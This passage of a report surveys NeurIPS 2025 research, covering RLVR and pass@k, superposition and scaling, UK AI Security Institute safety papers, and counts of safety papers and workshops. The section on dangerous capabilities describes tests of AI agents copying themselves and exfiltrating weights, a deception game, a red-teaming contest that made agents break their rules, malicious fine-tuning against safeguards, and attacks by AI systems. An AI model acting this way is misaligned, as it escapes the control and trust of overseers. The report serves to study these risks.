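|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh. The base model solves both problems if it gets enough attempts, while the trained model can no longer solve one of them, however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models from the Qwen and Llama families. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The team checked the base model's reasoning by hand on the hardest problems in one set. It had answered 25 of them correctly, and 24 of those had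 at least one valid solution.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but that the base model limits what it can do. Distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning did raise scores across the whole range of k. The awards committee praised the paper as a "critically important negative finding", though Choi disputed conclusions of this kind in her invited talk.

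Some later work supports the finding. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR learns only from answers the model produces, so it can shift probability between them but cannot learn from a solution that never appears. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the trade-off mathematically, deriving limits on how often two pass@k curves can cross. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This last result is weak support, since losing one problem on a 30-question test would produce the same fall.

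*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the best argument on the other side. In a typical setup, the model tries each training problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, p is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already so close to 1 that more training on that problem cannot raise it and only narrows the model's range of answers. In the paper's experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

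The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that during training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, 256 failures do not show that the base model was unable to solve a problem, because it might have succeeded once in a thousand attempts.

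*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why the difference between a rare ability and a new one may matter little. The chance of solving a long problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right 25% of the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RLVR raises that 25% to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 35% of the time. This would look like a new ability to anyone using the model, even though RLVR had only sharpened existing skills.

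Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also improved models with outside help. Before each round of RLVR, they gave the models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This fits what Yue and colleagues said about distillation, since the new reasoning came from a teacher.

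The measurements of Yue and colleagues have held up for common training recipes on fairly small models, better than their claim that the base model limits what RL can achieve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that RL mostly makes correct answers more likely on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability.

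Whether the base model sets the limit matters for safety testing, because if it did, testers could sample it many times and learn the worst that later RLVR might bring out. The ten-step example shows why they shouldn't rely on this. No practical test would catch an ability that appears once in a million attempts, but training could still make it common.

### Superposition and the size of a model

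Larger language models make better predictions, and the improvement follows a smooth curve that developers use to plan their spending. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), another runner-up, proposed an explanation based on superposition. A model may have a few thousand dimensions for representing things at each step (its width), but it must represent more than 50,000 word pieces as well as abstract concepts. In superposition, the model gives each of these features its own direction in the space and lets the directions overlap.

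Their toy model, adapted from one by Anthropic, compresses a long list of features, most of them zero, into m numbers and then reconstructs the list from those numbers. Its loss is the squared error in the reconstructed list. The team could control how much superposition occurred by adjusting weight decay, a setting that normally shrinks a network's weights.

With little superposition, the model represents the most frequent features cleanly and leaves out the rest. Its loss comes from the missing features, so the effect of extra width depends on how common those features are. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many feature directions are spread evenly in a model of width m, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. The loss depends on these squared overlaps, so doubling the width roughly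 halves it. This relationship holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when a few features are vastly more common than the others.

Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated word pieces as features and examined the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a prediction of the next piece. The overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, while the theory predicts an exponent of 1.

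The awards committee called superposition "the primary mechanism" behind the scaling laws, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Liu and colleagues call it an important one. They did not solve their toy model exactly, and it omits the layers that process text, though those layers should also contribute to the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that measuring the final layer does not identify the mechanism throughout the network. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) has since extended the idea to depth, using 152 language models of different shapes, and found that the best depth grew with parameter count.

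In a model 4,000 dimensions wide, two feature directions typically overlap by about 1.6%, so one active feature barely disturbs an attempt to read another out of the network. But if 100 features are active at once and their interference adds up randomly, the disturbance is about 16% of a feature's strength. Wider models have less of this noise, but some remains whenever there are more features than dimensions.

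Superposition helps a model predict, and Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones. Developers who take this advice may get models that are more efficient but harder to interpret.

### Papers on dangerous capabilities

The conference accepted work on safety in the narrow sense. In *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes ten papers it planned to present in San Diego.

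RepliBench tests the abilities an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, such as acquiring resources and getting its own weights out of the developer's systems. The institute built 20 evaluations with 65 tasks. Testing the abilities separately can give a warning before any model can copy itself, but it can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent must succeed at every stage in turn. An agent that completes each of five stages 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time.

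The attacks by AI systems that Lindsey reported in December 2026 have made such tests more urgent. The attacks were not self-replication, but an agent could get the resources it would need to replicate by breaking into other people's computers.

The institute also designed a social deception game to measure how well models can deceive others in pursuit of a long-term goal. A high score shows what a model could do if its goals were bad, but the model may still be honest outside the game.

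In a third project, the institute worked with the company Gray Swan AI to run what it calls the largest public red-teaming competition to date. In more than 40 realistic scenarios, 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They succeeded over 60,000 times, an average of about 30 times each. This shows the safeguards were easy to get around, but the failure rate also depends on how many attempts the participants made.

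Another of the ten papers shows that outsiders can weaken a model's safeguards even when its developer keeps the weights private. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers through a public interface, and the institute's red team found key limitations in the defences against malicious fine-tuning.

The institute also helped review 445 language model benchmarks. The reviewers found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and they made eight recommendations. Their complaint is similar to Mitchell's and also applies to safety. For example, a harmlessness benchmark might mostly reward a model for refusing any request that contains an alarming word.

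### The position paper track

Some arguments about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built, so they cannot rest on experiments alone. The new position paper track was open to such arguments. Authors submitted nearly 700 papers, and 496 remained after withdrawals and initial checks. The chairs accepted 40 of those, about 8%, compared with almost 25% in the main track.

NeurIPS (2025) explains that the chairs wanted to give each accepted paper more attention and start public discussion. They turned down some technically strong papers because following them required specialised knowledge. They also replaced the usual written replies to reviewers with a survey of authors, partly because research suggests that such replies can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors complained that so few places would limit the range of views. The chairs defended the decision for the pilot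 year but said future tracks should have the resources to accept a larger share.

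## How large safety's share of the program was

Estimates of safety's share of NeurIPS 2025 differ by a factor of about fifty. Boris the Brave thought "probably half a dozen posters" were specifically about safety, or 0.1% of the total. In a count posted in 2026 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many AI safety researchers write, 6.1% of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and two similar conferences were about safety. At that rate, about 320 of the 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS main track would be about safety.

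### How the count worked

The count covers the 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) have accepted since 2019. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

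| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The post gives no separate figure for NeurIPS but describes the three conferences' shares as similar, so 320 is a fair guess at the figure this method would produce.

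The team revised their instructions to the model until they thought its classifications were fair, and they published its reasoning for every paper. But they don't report an error rate for the safety label, and even a low one would matter because safety papers are rare. If the model mislabeled 2% of the roughly 11,500 other papers from 2025 as safety papers, about 230 of the 744 papers with that label would be mistakes.

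The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* describes a more careful procedure for a different collection of papers. Its researchers tested rules for identifying safety papers on a development set and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the papers it selected were about safety. They used these rules to train a classifier, which they then checked on a separate set of papers. The 74% threshold also shows how hard it is to identify safety papers, since a rule could pass even if about a quarter of its selections were wrong.

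### Six papers or 320

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from different definitions of safety. Interpretability is the count's largest subdomain, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). Together these four make up 73% of the papers.

The subjects closest to safety in the narrow sense are much smaller, with 106 papers between them, or 4.6% of the total. The same proportion of 320 would be about 15. Of the 106 papers, 55 are about testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 about scheming and deception, and 3 about biological risk. Another 9 are about control, which means using an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and 5 are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

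The narrow sense could also include monitoring (53 papers) and scalable oversight (164), the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. That would raise the estimate for NeurIPS 2025 to about 45. Both estimates are rough, because they assume that the meeting had the same mix of subjects as three conferences did over eight years. Newer subjects such as scheming probably had a larger share in 2025 than in the eight-year total, and some interpretability research is also meant to prevent severe harm.

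The two estimates differ by about 314 papers, and using the narrow sense instead of the broad one accounts for between 275 and 305 of them. Boris the Brave seems to have had something like the narrow sense in mind. He saw a lot of posters on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's output. He can't have included those posters in his half a dozen, even though Timaeus, the company he had just joined, was researching influence functions.

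The rest of the gap probably comes from how he looked for safety papers. He warned that the conference was "basically impossible to report accurately" and asked readers to treat his impressions as a random sample. He also wrote that safety came under the heading of "Social Applications", so he may have missed safety papers filed under language models or deep learning. The figure of six is almost certainly too low, because the UK AI Security Institute alone planned to present ten papers in San Diego, several of them on dangerous capabilities or ways to bypass safeguards.

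RepliBench, the institute's test of whether an AI agent could copy itself, is about safety in both the broad and narrow senses. Some papers are harder to classify. One NeurIPS paper reports that about 5% of a language model's neurons are responsible for its safe behaviour, and that patching them restores over 90% of its safety performance. This is clearly safety in the broad sense, but it counts in the narrow sense only if researchers can learn something about controlling much more capable systems from a chatbot's present refusals, which people in the field dispute.

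*Artificial Hivemind*, the prize-winning study of how similar chatbots' answers are, describes this similarity as a long-term safety risk. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts might therefore label it a safety paper, although the experiments measured variety in writing. The runner-up paper on superposition uses a toy model from interpretability research, but it aims to explain why larger models predict better, so it fits more naturally under capabilities. The runner-up paper on reinforcement learning and reasoning is also about capabilities, even though its results matter to people who run safety tests.

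The count also includes interpretability under safety but explainable AI under a separate class. A paper that examines the internals of a medical model to see which cell types it recognises could reasonably go in either. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers, so decisions like this can change the total considerably.

### What the growth shows

The number of safety papers grew faster than the conferences' total number of accepted papers, which nearly doubled from 2023 to 2025. The team found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025. If safety's share had stayed constant, there would have been about 187 in 2025.

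The same model classified every year's papers, so the classifier did not become looser over time. But it probably suits recent papers better than old ones, because the safety class is called "frontier & misalignment" and few people wrote in those terms in 2019. Researchers were already publishing many papers on how to fool image-recognition networks, yet the count includes only nine safety papers of any kind from that year. A 2025 paper on a similar attack against a chatbot would probably qualify as safety. If so, some of the growth comes from researchers applying an old interest to a new kind of system.

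The growth of language-model research probably explains much of the jump in safety's share from 2023 to 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a conference paper often takes a year or more from idea to publication. Much of the work on red-teaming and alignment training needs a model that follows instructions and sometimes refuses them. If a fixed fraction of language-model papers is about safety, safety's share of the program will rise as language models' share does, even if researchers care no more about safety than before.

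Growth was much slower under a wider definition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. Over the same year, safety papers in the 2026 count rose by 266%. The total number of accepted papers at the three conferences in the 2026 count rose by 35%, so responsible AI may not have gained any share, although Stanford HAI's set of conferences may be different. Responsible AI also includes much that is outside safety even in the broad sense, such as fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places in the category. The comparison suggests that attention may have moved from these older concerns towards safety, or that researchers now describe similar work differently.

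New labels are the hardest explanation to test, because a safety concern in an abstract may be why the researchers did the work, or they may have added it to make the work sound important. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 post, called parts of alignment and safety "completely mainstream" and said that safety concerns were part of the motivation for hundreds of papers, which fits the count of 370 for that year.

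*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers built by a former quantitative trader new to the field. He started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out and summarise those that were clearly about safety. He concluded, cynically, that most were not substantive, and that their authors were mainly trying to publish novel, well-cited work and get good jobs, not to lower the odds of a catastrophe. This is his impression, not a measurement. Work done for career reasons can also be useful, as he concedes when he says the database has helped him plan his own projects.

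Readers found problems with the database that apply to any count of this kind. One said it lacked articles from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability work, and some from Anthropic's interpretability site. The author agreed that he had no Distill articles and had missed two of Anthropic's, and said he would work on it. Others asked for LessWrong posts, and he replied that his first search had found too few and that he was working on a way to add them. The team behind the 2026 count acknowledges that it has the same gap, since much safety research never goes to a conference.

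Another reader wanted the database to separate research on making current models behave from research on keeping a superintelligence aligned. He wrote that people only hope the first will help with the second, and that Claude would need a warning that they are different. This is close to the distinction between the broad and narrow senses, which the team behind the 2026 count could not draw automatically either. They considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

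The best evidence of real growth comes from the count's separate analysis of who was behind the papers. The team searched the full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programs and funders. To count, a paper needed an affiliation or an acknowledgement, so a fashionable sentence in the abstract was not enough. The team found such ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. As a share of all accepted papers, that is a rise from about 0.2% to at least 1.3%. This roughly sevenfold rise starts from only five papers and is much smaller than the 25-fold rise in the headline figures.

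The team found no link between the other 804 papers from 2026 and the specialised safety groups, so most of the growth came from researchers outside those groups. This could be because safety had become an ordinary subject in machine learning or because many researchers had adopted the label, and both have probably happened.

### Safety beside reinforcement learning

Even at 6% of the program, safety would not have been one of the dominant subjects in 2025. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed the accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the largest and fastest-growing field. They link this to renewed interest in autonomous agents and in systems that learn by interacting with the world. They also found that European researchers specialised in explainable AI, including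 interpretability and safety.

Authors' keywords give a similar impression. In Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, the eight most common are five ways of writing "large language model", two of writing "reinforcement learning", and "diffusion models", with no safety terms. The two spellings of reinforcement learning appear 277 times, equal to about 5% of accepted papers and slightly below the count's estimate for safety. Safety was not necessarily the bigger subject, because many reinforcement learning papers use more specific keywords. Safety papers are also spread over terms such as "interpretability" and "jailbreak". The two subjects overlap too, since developers use reinforcement learning to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

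In *Reflection*, an undergraduate who works on AI safety calls reinforcement learning "the big gravitational center of the conference". He writes that people tended to lose interest when they heard he worked on something else, and that being an undergraduate from a lesser-known lab didn't help. Like Boris the Brave, he had a better time at the workshops.

### Workshops in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Safety had been a workshop subject for some years. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) described what its organisers believed was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 to researchers who explained well how their work related to that risk.

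Official lists give the number of workshops in later years. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists 56. For 2025, NeurIPS lists 55 in San Diego, and a separate announcement (NeurIPS, 2025) covers the eight in Mexico City. NeurIPS (2026) has accepted 102 for this year's meeting, with 48 in Sydney on 11 and 12 December, and 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta on 12 and 13 December.

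A simple rule is to count a workshop if its title refers to the safety, security, trustworthiness, reliability, robustness, interpretability, explainability or alignment of AI systems, or to responsible AI, adversaries or red-teaming. This leaves out workshops whose titles mention only fairness, privacy or regulation, as well as the 2025 workshop on aligning theorists with experimentalists and a 2026 workshop on responsible communication by researchers.

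| Year | Workshops | Safety in title, by this rule | Share | "Safe", "safety" or "safeguards" in title | "Agent" or "agentic" in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56 | 10 | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 63 | 7 | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| 2026 | 102 | 18 | 18% | 2 | 23 |

By this measure, safety's share of the program fell in 2025 and only returned to its 2024 level in 2026. The seven titles from 2025 include a workshop on generative AI for health, because of the word "trust". They leave out Lock-LLM, Regulatable ML and the workshop on evaluating language models, which all dealt with safety in the broad sense. Adding those three brings 2025 to 10 of 63, or 16%.

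Counting the 2024 workshops as generously would raise that year's figure just as much. It would add the workshops on Regulatable ML, evaluating the broader impacts of generative AI, and Foundation Model Interventions. The last one's title doesn't mention safety, but its NeurIPS schedule includes talks on interpretability, a panel with Neel Nanda, and posters on steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. The 2024 total would then be 13 of 56, or 23%, so the share still fell in 2025.

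The drop of only a few workshops is weak evidence of how much research people were doing. The chairs choose workshops partly for balance. Salim and colleagues received 204 proposals for 2024 and wrote that they had to turn down strong ones on large language models because there were so many. Reinforcement learning, part of the dominant field of 2025, appeared in only one workshop title that year. A subject can therefore gain papers without gaining workshops, as safety did between 2024 and 2025.

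The 2026 list has moved much further towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Five of its 18 safety titles mention them, including "Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development" and "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond". Others cover the security of language models, the reliability of AI judges and the safety of children. No title mentions loss of control or catastrophe, and the one that contains the word "extinction", "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?", appears to be about the future of science.
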